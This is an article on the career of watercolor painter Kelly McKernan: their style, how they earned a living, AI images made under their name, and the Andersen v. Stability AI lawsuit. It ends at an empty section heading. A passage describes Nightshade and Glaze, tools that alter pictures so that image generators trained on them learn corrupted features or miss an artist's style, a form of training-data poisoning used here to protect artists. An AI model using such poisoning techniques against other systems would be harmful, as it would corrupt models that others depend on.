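# The career of Kelly McKernan, watercolor artist and plaintiff in Andersen v. Stability AI

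## Training and first exhibitions in Georgia, 2002 to 2012

Kelly McKernan (born 1986) is an American painter and illustrator who lives in Nashville, Tennessee, and works mainly in watercolor and acryla gouache, an opaque, matte, water-based paint with an acrylic binder. Most of the pictures show women, in colors that AP lists as bright greens, blues, pinks and purples. People outside illustration usually know McKernan's name because of text-to-image generators, AI systems such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney that make pictures from a written description, or prompt. A prompt can include an artist's name, and *AI-generated images breach copyright law, artists say* (Woods and Ma, 2023) reported that people had used McKernan's in prompts more than 12,000 times. Generators learn from images and their captions, called training data, and McKernan says that this data included McKernan's own paintings.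 In January 2023, McKernan and two other artists, Sarah Andersen and Karla Ortiz, sued three companies over it. Their case, Andersen v. Stability AI, is a proposed class action, in which a few named plaintiffs ask the court to let them represent many others.

### From DeviantArt to Kennesaw State

In an early 2012 interview with 1xRun, a publisher of limited-edition art prints, McKernan remembered telling their art teachers on the first day of every school year that they wanted to become an artist.

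They found like-minded people online. In 2002, as a high school student of fifteen or sixteen, McKernan joined DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work and comment on each other's. They wanted to make friends with other artists, according to Ta, in *Artist takes legal action alleging AI copies their creative style*, and they described their younger self to Woods and Ma as "very eager for feedback and community." Money didn't come into it. McKernan went on posting there for two decades and built up a solid following, so their DeviantArt page goes back further than the degree or any gallery show. (DeviantArt is also one of the three companies they sued.)

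In 2009 McKernan earned a Bachelor of Fine Arts, with a concentration in drawing and painting, from Kennesaw State University, a public university northwest of Atlanta. They seem to have had mixed feelings about the course. In *Draw inspiration from your distractions*, an episode of the podcast Your Creative Push from after the move to Nashville, McKernan said that college had not been giving them what they needed. They set themselves a project, "30 paintings," and finished it with a full portfolio, which many of their classmates did not have. They concluded that nobody has to go into debt to learn what they want to learn. But art school was also where McKernan discovered Art Nouveau, the decorative style of around 1900 that they still invoke when describing their own pictures. The thirty paintings probably helped a good deal when McKernan began exhibiting and illustrating in the year they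 graduated, because galleries and art directors judge beginners by their portfolios.

McKernan had trained in traditional painting but in these early years concentrated on combining film photography and advanced darkroom techniques with water-based paint, according to *Kelly McKernan*, an undated biography on the contemporary art site Artist Day. A reasonable guess for its date is 2010 or 2011, because it mentions an artists' collective called Cheap Paper but not PRISMA, the collective to which McKernan belonged by early 2012.

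McKernan was painting young women in vague settings, surrounded by symbols and torn between natural inclination and reasoning. The contrast between photograph and paint was meant to echo that conflict. One visitor to the Artist a Day site liked the art but thought the women looked free and at one with nature, with no inner struggle. This is only one comment, but it suggests that much of the scheme depended on the artist's statement.

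Saatchi Art's *Kelly Mckernan*, a biography written after the move to Nashville, still describes the women as caught between inclination and reasoning but no longer mentions film or darkrooms.

### "Suspension," "Desinence" and the turn to watercolor

When 1xRun asked about their first piece, McKernan had no idea what it was. They instead named a work called "Suspension" as a turning point and credited it with leading to the style they had in 2012. They didn't say what year they made it or explain what changed in it.

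By early 2012 McKernan was making watercolors of ethereal female figures that drew on the artist's own experience. In *Artists that inspire me* (2013), a blogger admired the women's fragile look, the transparency of the layers, and the little squares in the background of some of the paintings. Thin washes of watercolor let the paper and earlier washes show through, while gouache, which the blogger also mentioned, covers what is underneath.

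McKernan listed their influences for 1xRun roughly in the order they had encountered them. Very early influences included the surrealists Salvador Dalí and René Magritte, for their dreamy imagery, and Henri de Toulouse-Lautrec, for his expressiveness. In art school McKernan found Art Nouveau, with its flowing line and women set among ornament, and named Alphonse Mucha, Gustav Klimt, Aubrey Beardsley and a "Mary MacDonald," presumably the Glasgow artist and designer Margaret Macdonald. Around the same time, McKernan returned to their childhood fairy tale books and took inspiration from the illustrations of Edmund Dulac and Arthur Rackham.

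McKernan picked Beardsley as the dead artist they would most like to work with, because of his linework and characters. Among living artists they picked João Ruas, who works in a wide range of media. They especially loved his textures and how his heavily textured pictures still looked as if he had made them on a flat surface. This probably appealed to McKernan because they had been combining photographs with paint. They also listed James Jean, Tran Nguyen, Sam Weber and Ray Caesar, without giving reasons. On the podcast McKernan added annuals such as *Spectrum*, which collects fantasy and science fiction art. Art Nouveau has been the most lasting of these influences. Ta reported that McKernan was still calling their style "electric art nouveau" in 2023.

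McKernan described how they made one painting from this period. In January 2012 they had just finished a piece called "Clandestine" and were eager to make a striking, haunting image for a change. They decided that most of the effect would have to come from the eyes, so they started sketching wide-eyed girls and used the first sketch. They started the painting the next morning and worked on it for about 20 hours over two days.

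McKernan chose the title "Desinence" before starting to paint, as they did for most of their pictures. They had seen the word a few weeks earlier as a dictionary's word of the day. It means an ending, most often the ending of a word. McKernan said the title helped shape the piece. They didn't say how, but its influence most likely shows in the girl's face. McKernan thought a viewer can't quite tell whether she is frightened and helpless or is accepting her fate with regret, and such acceptance would imply that something is ending.

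So McKernan started from a mood, chose a feature to convey it, and had a sketch and a title before picking up a brush. They later said on *Your Creative Push* that they had come to plan their work much more, because starting without an intention can mean a lot of searching, and planning leads to a final result sooner. "Desinence" looks like an early example of that planning, or at least of how quickly a picture can be finished when the first sketch is right.

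One of the watercolor paints contained mica, a shiny mineral that gave the original a slight glimmer ordinary ink can't reproduce. The plan for the 1xRun edition was therefore to embellish the prints by hand to keep some of the shimmer. The original was due at Young Blood Gallery in Atlanta for a group show, "What's Not To Love?", scheduled for February 4 to 25. Asked why anyone should buy a print, McKernan suggested that people might want one to solve the girl's mystery.

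### Galleries, books and full-time work

McKernan showed at several Atlanta galleries, including Young Blood and Beep Beep Gallery in Midtown. Two curators, Mark Basehore and James McConnell, had founded Beep Beep in a do-it-yourself spirit as a platform for emerging artists. As the gallery prepared to close at the end of 2015, Creative Loafing's *Arts Issue* described it as a place where newcomers and younger people could look at art and buy it without feeling intimidated. The gallery was not especially profitable. McKernan also collected art. They started by trading work with other artists, then bought a print by Megan Frauenhoffer and, not long before the 1xRun interview, a very small piece by the local artist Lucha Rodriguez.

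McKernan was also showing in California. Together, the biographies on Your Creative Push and Saatchi Art list Thinkspace Gallery, Gallery 1988, Gallery Nucleus and Subtext Gallery among the places where McKernan had exhibited since 2009. Both date from after the move to Nashville, so some of those shows may have taken place in later years. But McKernan was already exhibiting with various West Coast galleries by early 2012, according to 1xRun's introduction to the interview.

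McKernan worked as an illustrator alongside the gallery work from the start. After graduating in 2009, they had illustrated three published children's books by early 2012. Biographies from the Nashville years still list three, so children's books seem to have been a way into the profession that McKernan did not pursue much further. The art and design publications *Curvy* and *Semi-Permanent* had also printed their pictures, and McKernan expected to be in the 2012 *Semi-Permanent* book.

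Through PRISMA, an international collective, McKernan gained colleagues well beyond Atlanta. Kaspian Shore founded the group in November 2011, according to *PRISMA Collective*, an exhibition announcement from the San Francisco gallery Modern Eden. A few months later it had 25 members, many of whom were already among McKernan's favorite artists. The group planned a couple of small shows for 2012 and a large annual one in 2013, and it carried out much of this plan. McKernan made *Harbinger*, a 16-by-20-inch watercolor, for the third annual PRISMA show, at Spoke Art Gallery in San Francisco (McKernan, 2015). By its sixth year the collective had held four major exhibitions in the United States and was opening another at Modern Eden, with McKernan among the 17 artists.

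McKernan was curating a show for June 2012 at MINT Gallery in Atlanta, and planned to pair local favorites with artist friends from other countries. MINT is a nonprofit that gives contemporary and experimental artists room to take risks outside commercial constraints, according to a description published by Atlanta Contemporary, another art space in the city.

For at least part of this time, McKernan had to earn money outside art. On Your Creative Push, they traced their worst creative moment to getting a job as a preschool teacher, which they said taught them what they didn't want. They also compared drawing to a muscle, saying that skill and confidence both start to fade when an artist stops for a while. The episode notes don't give a year for the teaching job, but it was most likely between McKernan's degree and 2012, when they became a full-time artist.

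That last date appears in Modern Eden's *Aura*, the gallery's page for a 2024 painting, and in *Artists that inspire me*, the blog post from July 2013. Both probably rely on McKernan's own account of their career, so they are hardly independent sources. Still, the blogger wrote only a year or so after the event, when there had been little time for the date to change in retelling. According to the same post, McKernan was living in Tennessee. They were still in Atlanta for the 1xRun interview in early 2012, so they went full-time and left Georgia within about a year and a half.

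## Painting and earning a living in Nashville, 2012 to 2022

McKernan probably moved from Atlanta to Nashville between June 2012, when their show at MINT was scheduled, and July 2013, when they were living in Tennessee. The Saatchi Art profile that McKernan opened in 2013 gives Nashville as their home, though they may have changed the text later.

The move to Nashville may not have affected McKernan's painting sales much. Most of the galleries listed in McKernan's biographies are in California, and paintings can be shipped there as easily from Tennessee as from Georgia. But Nashville had many musicians who needed album art.

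### A woman and a world

McKernan painted brightly colored women. In *I had rent due yesterday, and I'm $200 short* (Noveck and O'Brien, 2023), McKernan called the style "surreal, ethereal" and said it dealt with "discomfort in the human journey." *Is A.I. Art Stealing from Artists?* (RealClearBooks, 2023) describes nymphlike figures in acid colors, in a blend of Art Nouveau and science fiction. Dina Temple-Raston, host of the podcast Click Here, said in an episode that MIT CSAIL Alliances rebroadcast that the paintings reminded her of old Grateful Dead album covers, with women in place of the skulls and skeletons.

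The Grateful Dead comparison is a good one because San Francisco's psychedelic poster artists of the 1960s borrowed heavily from Mucha and other Art Nouveau designers, but used bright, clashing colors. McKernan's own label, "electric art nouveau," would also suit many of their posters.

McKernan's artist statements changed over the years. The early ones described women torn between inclination and reasoning, and the Saatchi Art version adds that some of them have reached a moment of resolution. The Modern Eden gallery's page for the 2017 painting *Fledgeling* places the conflict between the woman and her surroundings instead. It says the work "always revolves around two forces: A woman and a world," which are sometimes in harmony and sometimes opposed, and that the woman often stares out at everything that isn't her. This version is easier to check against a painting, because a viewer can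 see whether a figure stands apart from her surroundings but can't see her reasoning.

McKernan told Click Here that most of the paintings are self-portraits, "even if they're not my face." McKernan was already drawing on personal experience in 2012, so this is probably an old habit.

"Fledgeling" is 16 inches square, in watercolor, acrylic and 22-karat gold leaf on panel. Modern Eden seems to have sold it through a group exhibition called "Heavy Metal Lover." That title may explain the gold, but McKernan had also discovered Klimt, who used gold leaf, in art school. "Harbinger," from the third PRISMA show, was a plain watercolor. Modern Eden's "Aura," from 2024, is acryla gouache on a wood panel 12 inches square, with no watercolor. Three paintings aren't enough to establish a trend, but McKernan seems to have become more comfortable with opaque paint and hard surfaces.

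Like "Desinence," several of the later titles are about change. A fledgling is a young bird just ready to fly, and a harbinger is a sign of something coming. Ta illustrated McKernan's style with an undated painting called "Liminal," which means on a threshold. If McKernan kept choosing titles before starting to paint, the titles are a fair guide to what the artist had in mind.

### Working in watercolor

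McKernan explained their materials in *A beginner's guide to watercolour tools*, published on Creative Bloq and originally in the digital art magazine ImagineFX. They discovered watercolor as a teenager, well before the darkroom experiments of their early career. People usually tell McKernan how hard the medium is. McKernan handles this by controlling what they can and accepting what the water does otherwise.

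McKernan prefers hot-press paper, the smoothest of the three watercolor textures, because it allows sharper details, though they say the bumpier cold-press and rough papers give more vibrant colors. This is slightly surprising given how much attention their colors get, but they seem to make up the difference with their paint, which they buy in tubes instead of dry pans because tubes give intense color right away. They advise beginners to start with 140-pound paper from a good brand, since heavier sheets are less likely to buckle when wet.

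McKernan paints mostly with small round Kolinsky sable brushes, from size 0 to size 6. Natural hair costs more than synthetic but holds liquid better. McKernan keeps several small, cheap palettes rather than one large one. Each has eight wells, which is enough because McKernan limits the number of colors in a picture. Having a separate palette for each painting lets them work on more than one at a time. Dried watercolor softens with water, so an old palette is easy to reuse.

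McKernan buys basic colors from Grumbacher and Winsor & Newton. For special effects they like Daniel Smith paints that granulate, which means the pigment settles on the paper in visible grains. They also use pans of gold and silver paint, so "Desinence" was not their only work with a shimmer. They warn against student-quality paint and point out that good paint lasts, since some of the colors they were using were more than five years old.

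McKernan most enjoys using tools that create texture, especially salt. A painter sprinkles it on a wet wash, where each crystal draws in water and pigment and leaves a pale, frosted mark. Kosher salt makes small marks, and ice cream salt makes larger ones. On smooth paper, the salt makes a painting look heavily textured while the surface stays flat, an effect McKernan had admired in João Ruas's work in 2012.

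McKernan occasionally uses masking fluid or tape to keep an area of paper free of paint. Transparent watercolor can only make a picture darker, so the light areas are bare or thinly covered paper. A painter who covers them by mistake can wet the paint and lift some of it off, but seldom gets back to clean white. The painter therefore has to know where the lights will go before the first wash, which is probably one reason McKernan came to plan so much. On Your Creative Push, they wondered whether thinking about an idea before starting was laziness or a way of working it out.

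The guide doesn't cover gouache, which is opaque, so a painter can put a light shape on top of a dark one. Painters who combine it with watercolor usually start with transparent washes, then add gouache for highlights and crisp edges. Ordinary gouache dissolves again when it gets wet, so a new layer can muddy the one underneath. Acryla gouache has an acrylic binder that makes it water-resistant once dry. McKernan can paint over it without disturbing it but can't wash it off, so they have to cover mistakes with another layer. They also can't revive a dried palette of it as they can with watercolor.

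### Who paid for what

McKernan had no single employer in these years and lived on many small sources of income. Matthew Butterick, one of the lawyers who filed the case for McKernan, lists most of them in a short biography in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion* (2023). Modern Eden uses almost the same wording, so both texts presumably come from McKernan. Neither gives dollar amounts, but McKernan later told Click Here that they typically made about $32,000 a year.

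Collectors bought McKernan's original paintings through galleries. At Modern Eden, the buyer pays the gallery for the painting and shipping, and if the painting is in a current show, the gallery normally sends it within a week of the show's closing. The gallery keeps a commission, often about half in this business, and the artist gets the rest. Modern Eden organizes many of its exhibitions around a theme, which partly determines what the artists paint. It was still showing McKernan's work in 2025, in its third annual Lunar New Year exhibition.

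Thinkspace and Gallery 1988, both in Los Angeles, also showed McKernan's work. Gallery 1988 made its name with art about films, television and other popular culture. That probably suited McKernan, who said on *Your Creative Push* that people considered much of their work fan art. They saw it as getting things they loved out of their system. (They also mentioned the video game *Transistor*, which came out in May 2014, so the episode can't be earlier than that.)

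Private clients commissioned paintings directly. The biographies mention these commissions without naming a client or a picture, so it is hard to tell how much they mattered.

McKernan could sell an original only once, but the online store also offered fine art prints and other products. People who couldn't afford a painting could buy a print, and McKernan could keep earning money from a popular picture for years. The 1xRun edition of "Desinence" had worked the same way, except that it was sold through a publisher.

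McKernan also traveled across the United States to sell work at comic-cons and other events. Creative Bloq's *Illustrator Kelly McKernan reveals the raw impact of AI on artists' lives* includes a photograph of McKernan with their paintings at a fantasy art show and describes a successful career of selling online and at events. Artists generally pay for their convention table, travel and stock in advance, and can lose money on a slow weekend. Noveck and O'Brien write that the pandemic made it harder for McKernan to earn a living. They don't explain how, but conventions and in-person workshops were among the first events to stop in 2020.

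McKernan also earned money from students by teaching workshops, sharing tutorials and mentoring through Patreon, a website where supporters pay an artist a regular subscription. Patreon opened in 2013, so this income began no earlier than that year. The mentoring seems to have been an important part of McKernan's work, because Creative Bloq's author note lists it alongside only gallery paintings and conventions. It was also probably the steadiest source of income, since members pay until they cancel. McKernan started teaching college later, in 2023.

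McKernan also used to get several illustration jobs a month, making book covers for self-publishing authors or album art for local Nashville musicians, according to Andrew Chow (2023), in TIME's *Kelly McKernan*. These clients were mostly spending their own money, since self-publishing authors have no publisher to hire an illustrator and local musicians often have no record label. If a cover took about 20 hours, as "Desinence" did, three would fill a week and a half of full-time work, on top of painting for galleries. Some probably took less time, since McKernan also makes digital illustrations, as Noveck and O'Brien note, and digital files are easier to correct when a client wants changes.

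The biographies also mention comics and games, without titles. Creative Bloq lists Dark Horse Comics, *Stranger Things* and ImagineFX as clients. At least some of the ImagineFX work was the watercolor guide. Dark Horse publishes the *Stranger Things* comics, so the other two names could refer to the same job. The smaller jobs were less prestigious, but they came every month and may well have brought in more money.

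### Finding buyers online

Nearly all of this income depended on strangers seeing the pictures. A gallery brings in its own visitors, but authors looking for a cover artist and future Patreon members have to come across McKernan's work somewhere. McKernan had no employer or publisher to advertise for them. They had begun posting pictures as a teenager for company, and now it was also a way to find customers. Posting in public cost almost nothing and reached people far from Nashville. Temple-Raston assumed that McKernan, like most artists today, put images online partly to find new business, and Ta described artists uploading to sites like DeviantArt in the hope of making a modest living.

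In early 2012 McKernan directed 1xRun's readers to their own website, the PRISMA Collective, Facebook, Twitter and a blog. The list left out DeviantArt, although McKernan was still posting there, according to Woods and Ma. The Saatchi Art profile followed in 2013, and by 2023 McKernan was also on Instagram.

Butterick and Modern Eden both mention McKernan's large social media following, but neither gives a number. Saatchi Art lists two followers, so their audience was evidently elsewhere.

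To bring in work, a post had to show the painting clearly and include McKernan's name, so that a buyer who liked the painting knew whom to hire. The clear image and attached name also made the post useful as training data.

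## AI images under McKernan's name and the decision to sue, 2022 to January 2023

Text-to-image generators reached a wide audience in the summer of 2022. Midjourney, a San Francisco company, opened its generator to everyone on July 12, and Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion in August. McKernan at first saw the new programs as a curiosity, according to Woods and Ma.

Then strangers began tagging McKernan on Twitter and Instagram in pictures McKernan had not made. In July 2023 McKernan told the radio station KCRW that this had started about a year earlier, so it probably began around the time Midjourney opened. McKernan clicked on one of the links and found a page full of images with McKernan's name attached.

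McKernan said on Click Here that the pictures used their name but didn't look like their work. Yet they told Chow that the images they saw on Twitter felt like "unfinished sketches in my head," which they found disturbing. They may have been remembering different pictures, since Midjourney released new versions in July and November and the imitations apparently became more accurate.

### "In the style of Kelly McKernan"

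People were typing McKernan's name into their prompts. In August 2022 the website Metaverse Post recommended "Kelly McKernan" as a term for making pictures in the style of *The Lord of the Rings*, and it listed hundreds of other artists in the same way. Midjourney also encouraged the use of artists' names. Hyperallergic's *Database of Artists Used to Train AI Leaks to the Public* describes court documents that include February 2022 messages from Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, promoting a new style feature. "It's mostly artist names," Holz wrote. "4000 artist names, 1000 styles."

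An image generator learns an artist's name from captions. During training, the program receives a picture covered in random noise, along with its caption, and estimates the noise. It repeats this with an enormous number of pictures, adjusting itself after each error. If "Kelly McKernan" often appears in the captions of pictures with acid colors, flowing lines and staring women, the program makes smaller errors once it connects the name with those features. When a user types the name, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, and the name steers each step toward those features, so the user doesn't have to describe the style. Users can combine the name with any subject, and people used McKernan's for owls, cyborgs, gothic funerals and alien motorcycles.

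This works better for some artists than for others. *Glaze* (2023), a paper about software that protects pictures from imitation, gives the example of Greg Rutkowski, many of whose artworks appear in training data labeled with his name. A name alone can fail if the artist is less well known or has less art online. An imitator can then train the generator further on that artist's pictures, and as few as 20 may be enough. McKernan had a solid following but was far less famous than Rutkowski, so their name was probably a weaker prompt.

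Uses of the name are easier to count in Midjourney than in other generators. Midjourney's users typed their prompts into shared rooms on the chat platform Discord, where everyone could read them, unless they paid an extra $20 a month for privacy. The count of roughly 12,000 uses of McKernan's name comes from these public prompts. Chow instead reports more than 11,000 images on the same server. *Artists Against AI*, a law review note by Quinn, cites NPR's reporting but changes the 12,000 uses of the name to 12,000 images.

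The prompt count is the better figure because Woods and Ma reported it within months of the discovery and it is clear what it counts. One user may try a prompt dozens of times, and Midjourney usually returned four pictures for each prompt, so the count doesn't show how many people or pictures were involved. It also leaves out private prompts and everything made with Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run on their own computer.

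### Thirty paintings or fifty

McKernan also discovered that their paintings were in LAION-5B, a public index of links to about five billion captioned images. Artists can search the index by name. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which opened Andersen v. Stability AI, links to two pages of search results for McKernan.

LAION is a nonprofit in Hamburg, Germany, and LAION-5B is one of its datasets, not a company in Sweden as the narrator of Click Here said. Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher, runs the project. According to Noveck and O'Brien, LAION has largely escaped copyright challenges because it stores links to images and not the images themselves. A company that trains a generator has to download the images, which probably explains why the artists sued the companies and not LAION. They alleged that Stability AI had paid LAION to create the index.

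McKernan has given different figures for how many of their paintings AI generators used. They told KCRW it was "over 50 artworks." On Click Here they said "more than 50%" of their paintings, but later in the episode said "50 or so." The percentage is probably a slip. If 50 paintings were more than half of their work, McKernan would have made fewer than 100, which is hard to believe of someone who had exhibited since 2009 and painted full-time since 2012.

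The complaint's figure of "over thirty" McKernan works in the training data is the safest, because lawyers had to be prepared to defend it in court. It is a minimum, so 50 could still be right. The complaint also counts more than 200 works by Andersen and at least twelve by Ortiz.

Even 50 pictures may be too few for a generator to learn a style. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) tested three generators on human faces and art styles and estimated that they needed 200 to 600 images to produce a recognizable imitation. So it is uncertain how much of the likeness came from McKernan's own paintings.

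Two things could explain the gap. Galleries, shops and fans often post the same painting on several websites, so thirty works can appear as many more than thirty images. The training data presumably also included many works by Mucha and Klimt, and a generator could have learned something like McKernan's style partly from those. The complaint about copying doesn't depend on either explanation, because a company that downloads even one painting has made a copy, whether or not its generator learns to imitate the artist.

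### From unanswered messages to a lawsuit

Before suing, McKernan replied to people who tagged them on Twitter, saying they were uncomfortable and had not agreed to this use of their name or work. They also wrote to some of the companies, introducing themselves as "little artist here" and asking them to stop. McKernan told Noveck and O'Brien that none of the companies answered.

Meanwhile, other people were uploading AI-generated images with McKernan's name in the metadata to Redbubble and other print-on-demand websites. McKernan told KCRW that these sellers were making a steady living, but gave no sales figures. McKernan told Creative Bloq that they felt hopeless and weren't painting because there seemed to be no point.

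DeviantArt, where McKernan had posted since 2002, then released its own generator, DreamUp, on November 9, 2022. It ran on Stable Diffusion, and only paying subscribers could use it. One plan cost $9.95 a month and allowed 200 prompts. Artists whose pictures had gone into the training data received nothing. McKernan was livid, according to Woods and Ma, and wrote about it on social media.

In December 2022 McKernan published a post saying that they were a small artist and that the generators were affecting their work and career. It spread widely and reached Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco concept artist who had designed Doctor Strange's costume for the films. Ortiz was helping gather artists for a possible class action and asked whether McKernan was interested. "I was like, absolutely," McKernan recalled on Click Here.

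Butterick and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm had already sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November, on behalf of programmers whose code had helped train GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Visual artists then started contacting Butterick. McKernan therefore joined a case others were already preparing, and the lawyers filed it no more than about six weeks after the post.

### What the artists asked for

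Andersen, McKernan and Ortiz filed the complaint against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt on January 13, 2023. Fortune ran Noveck and O'Brien's AP story under a headline that wrongly calls McKernan one of the first artists to sue OpenAI, though the story itself lists the right companies. West Hawaii Today ran the same story under the headline *Visual artists fight back against AI companies for repurposing their work*, which doesn't mention OpenAI, so the mistake was probably Fortune's.

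The three asked to represent everyone in the United States who owned the copyright in a picture that the companies' generators had trained on, a group they estimated to include at least thousands of people. They sought unspecified damages and a permanent court order against the companies' conduct. They also wanted the companies to change their generators so that any output incorporating an artist's work would carry the original's copyright information, such as the artist's name.

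Much of their argument was about competition. Previously, a buyer who wanted a picture in an artist's style had to hire the artist or license an existing image. Now, by Stability AI's estimate, $10 bought about 5,000 images on its website DreamStudio. In a press release that Vice quoted, the law firm warned that such products would eliminate "artist" as a viable career. It compared them with music streaming, which had found a way to operate within the law.

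The complaint lists sixteen copyright registrations for Andersen and none for McKernan. This was a weakness, because American artists generally have to register a work before they can sue over it.

DeviantArt was the only defendant the artists did not accuse of building Stable Diffusion. They sued it partly because it sold DreamUp, which they said competed with DeviantArt's own members, and they also accused it of failing to defend those members. Its terms of service had long prohibited commercial use of the pictures on the site, but it took no action against Stability AI. On November 11, 2022, its chief executive, Moti Levy, told members in an audio session that using Stable Diffusion had been his decision. That afternoon, DeviantArt added a paragraph to its terms that allowed some scraping for machine learning.

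To support their account, the artists estimated that 3.3 million DeviantArt images were in LAION-Aesthetics, a part of LAION-5B that Stability AI used for extra training. They also put DeviantArt's share at one image in fifty. Both can't be right, because they said LAION-Aesthetics held 600 million images, which would make the share about one in 180. The complaint doesn't trace any of McKernan's paintings to DeviantArt. Its claim for breach of contract is mainly about personal data, although most of its account of DeviantArt concerns art. McKernan had good reason to feel let down by the site, but a breach of contract is harder to show.

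### Copying, style and name

McKernan objected to the copying of their paintings, the imitation of their style and the use of their name. Different laws cover these complaints, and the artists' case was stronger on some than on others.

The copying claim is the most straightforward, because copyright gives artists control over copies of their work. Holz had openly said that Midjourney did not seek artists' consent, arguing that nobody could trace the owners of a hundred million images. The artists replied that many of the image links led to a few websites that keep ownership records. Stability AI relied on fair use, the rule in American law that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Its spokesperson told Vice that anyone who disagreed misunderstood the technology and the law.

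The artists also alleged that Stable Diffusion stores compressed copies of its training images and blends them, and they called it a "21st-century collage tool." Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, told Woods and Ma that generators learn patterns instead, and that collage might count as fair use anyway. The collage description was a poor choice, because the artists could have made their point about downloading without it and the model is far too small to hold usable copies of billions of pictures, though generators can sometimes reproduce a training image closely.

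They also conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training image. In *I Can't Get No Compensation*, Rosenfeld, Stulberg and George (2023) listed this concession among several obstacles to the suit, along with the fact that the artists had not identified specific works the companies had copied or specific outputs that infringed. The three are lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, a firm with clients in the AI industry, but their criticisms are fair, because the complaint mostly argues about billions of images at once.

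In a court filing quoted by Noveck and O'Brien, Stability AI said it creates "entirely new and unique images" that rarely or never resemble the training data. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the outputs are copies, but it doesn't address whether the company needed permission to download the paintings.

Style is much harder for an artist to defend. Copyright protects a particular picture, but the statute excludes ideas and methods. If a human illustrator studied McKernan's work and painted a new woman in acid colors, McKernan would normally have no claim. Quinn reports a possible counterargument from Jane Ginsburg, a law professor at Columbia. Because a generator draws directly on the works it trained on, emulating a style may be harder to distinguish from wrongful copying. The complaint tries to narrow the issue by defining "in the style of" as work that others would accept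 as the artist's own. It calls such pictures "Fakes" and argues that the companies are responsible when their customers make them, a claim known as vicarious infringement.

McKernan told KCRW that they liked this term because the input was stolen data and the output used both that data and their name. On Click Here, they argued that people's use of the name shows there is something uniquely Kelly McKernan in the results, and that McKernan should have control over it. Thousands of people probably typed the name because it improved their pictures, but this is better evidence that the name is valuable than that copyright covers the style.

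California's right of publicity, a separate law, lets people object when a business uses their name to sell something without consent. The artists alleged that the companies had advertised their generators this way. Holz's messages about artist names would have helped show that Midjourney promoted the practice, but the original complaint doesn't quote them or any advertisement that mentions McKernan. Most known uses of McKernan's name were in prompts typed by customers.

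McKernan also told Creative Bloq that generated images could displace an artist's own work in Google results for the artist's name, where a client might look before hiring. They said in the same interview that they had no issue with AI itself. McKernan argued that the companies should have asked artists to opt in, because artists who don't know they are in a dataset can't opt out.

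## Work, teaching and the court case since 2023

McKernan's income seems to have fallen by almost a third in 2023, the year the lawsuit began. They told Click Here that they believed they had made about $22,000 "this year," down from their usual $32,000. They probably meant 2023, because the episode is from January 2024. Temple-Raston mentions in it that Ed Newton-Rex, formerly of Stability AI, had started the nonprofit Fairly Trained earlier that month, and he started it in January 2024.

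Both figures are rough. McKernan didn't say whether they were before or after expenses such as convention tables, or whether the $22,000 included pay from teaching.

### Lost commissions and other explanations

McKernan blamed AI image generators, telling Chow that a client could now use McKernan's name to get something "close enough and good enough" at a fraction of the price. Chow reported that McKernan's book cover and album art jobs were becoming scarce. According to Click Here, the top Google result for "Kelly McKernan artwork" was for a time a picture made with Midjourney.

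The amounts are plausible. If a cover paid $500, for example, twenty lost jobs would account for the $10,000, and McKernan had been getting several jobs a month. The timing also fits, since the generators reached a wide audience in the second half of 2022. But McKernan didn't name a client who had switched to a generator, and other things could have reduced their income in the same year. Prices had risen sharply, which left authors, musicians and collectors with less to spend. Twitter, where McKernan found some of their audience, was changing quickly under a new owner. The lawsuit, the interviews and the teaching took time away from painting.

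The imitations had also put McKernan off painting for a while. That could have left McKernan with less work to sell, and so less income, even if every client had stayed.

Research on freelancers gives the explanation some support. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied more than a million job posts on a large freelancing website. They compared jobs that AI could do with jobs that depended more on manual skills, before and after the new programs came out. A general slump should affect both groups, so a gap that opens between them is better evidence that AI had an effect. They found that image generators reduced posts for image work, such as graphic design and 3D modeling, by about 17%.

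That is good evidence that clients were hiring fewer people to make pictures, but weaker evidence about McKernan, whose clients often came through social media and wanted a particular artist. McKernan's income fell by nearly twice that percentage, although commissions were only part of it. Either the generators hurt McKernan more than most, which is possible for someone whose name was a popular prompt, or something else contributed. Lost commissions probably explain a good part of the fall, but nobody has shown how much.

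### Teaching, Nightshade and new exhibitions

In 2023 McKernan began teaching illustration at Nossi College of Art in Nashville. Modern Eden calls them a professor in its biography, but on Click Here McKernan described the job as an adjunct position, which usually means part-time work paid by the course, and said they took it to make ends meet. The job was awkward because McKernan thought entry-level jobs were disappearing from the profession they were preparing students for, and the students were worried too.

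As of December 2026, Nossi College of Art and Design's website doesn't list McKernan. But its *Faculty & Staff* page names only one person in illustration, the program director, so a part-time teacher probably wouldn't appear there. In 2025, Modern Eden was still using the biography that mentions the job.

In September 2023 TIME put McKernan on its first TIME100 AI list, which names the hundred people it considers most influential in artificial intelligence. McKernan, a freelance watercolor painter, was an unusual choice and owed the place more to the lawsuit than to the paintings. In the profile, McKernan told Chow that companies were dismissing concept artists, graphic designers and stock artists because they were "moving to AI." Chow thought the artists' lawsuits would be hard to win.

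McKernan was also one of the first artists to use Nightshade, a program from the University of Chicago lab that made Glaze. When McKernan spoke to Click Here, the lab was adding Nightshade to a painting the artist had just finished. The program changes a digital picture so slightly that people hardly notice, but a model detects features of something else, so a picture of a dog might register as a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts drawing cats for people who ask for dogs. Glaze works in a similar way but disguises the artist's style.

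Temple-Raston called the technique "a watermark on steroids," which is misleading, because a watermark identifies a picture, while Nightshade corrupts what a model learns from it. Nightshade also could not affect paintings that companies had already downloaded. One altered picture would make almost no difference, so the technique depends on many artists using it, or on a subject that appears in few training images.

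McKernan kept exhibiting, including in Modern Eden's 2025 Lunar New Year show, whose themes included the snake, new beginnings and good fortune. Image generators probably threaten this part of McKernan's business least, because a collector who buys a painting on panel wants the physical object, not just the image file that an author needs for a cover.

### Why McKernan lost the copyright claim

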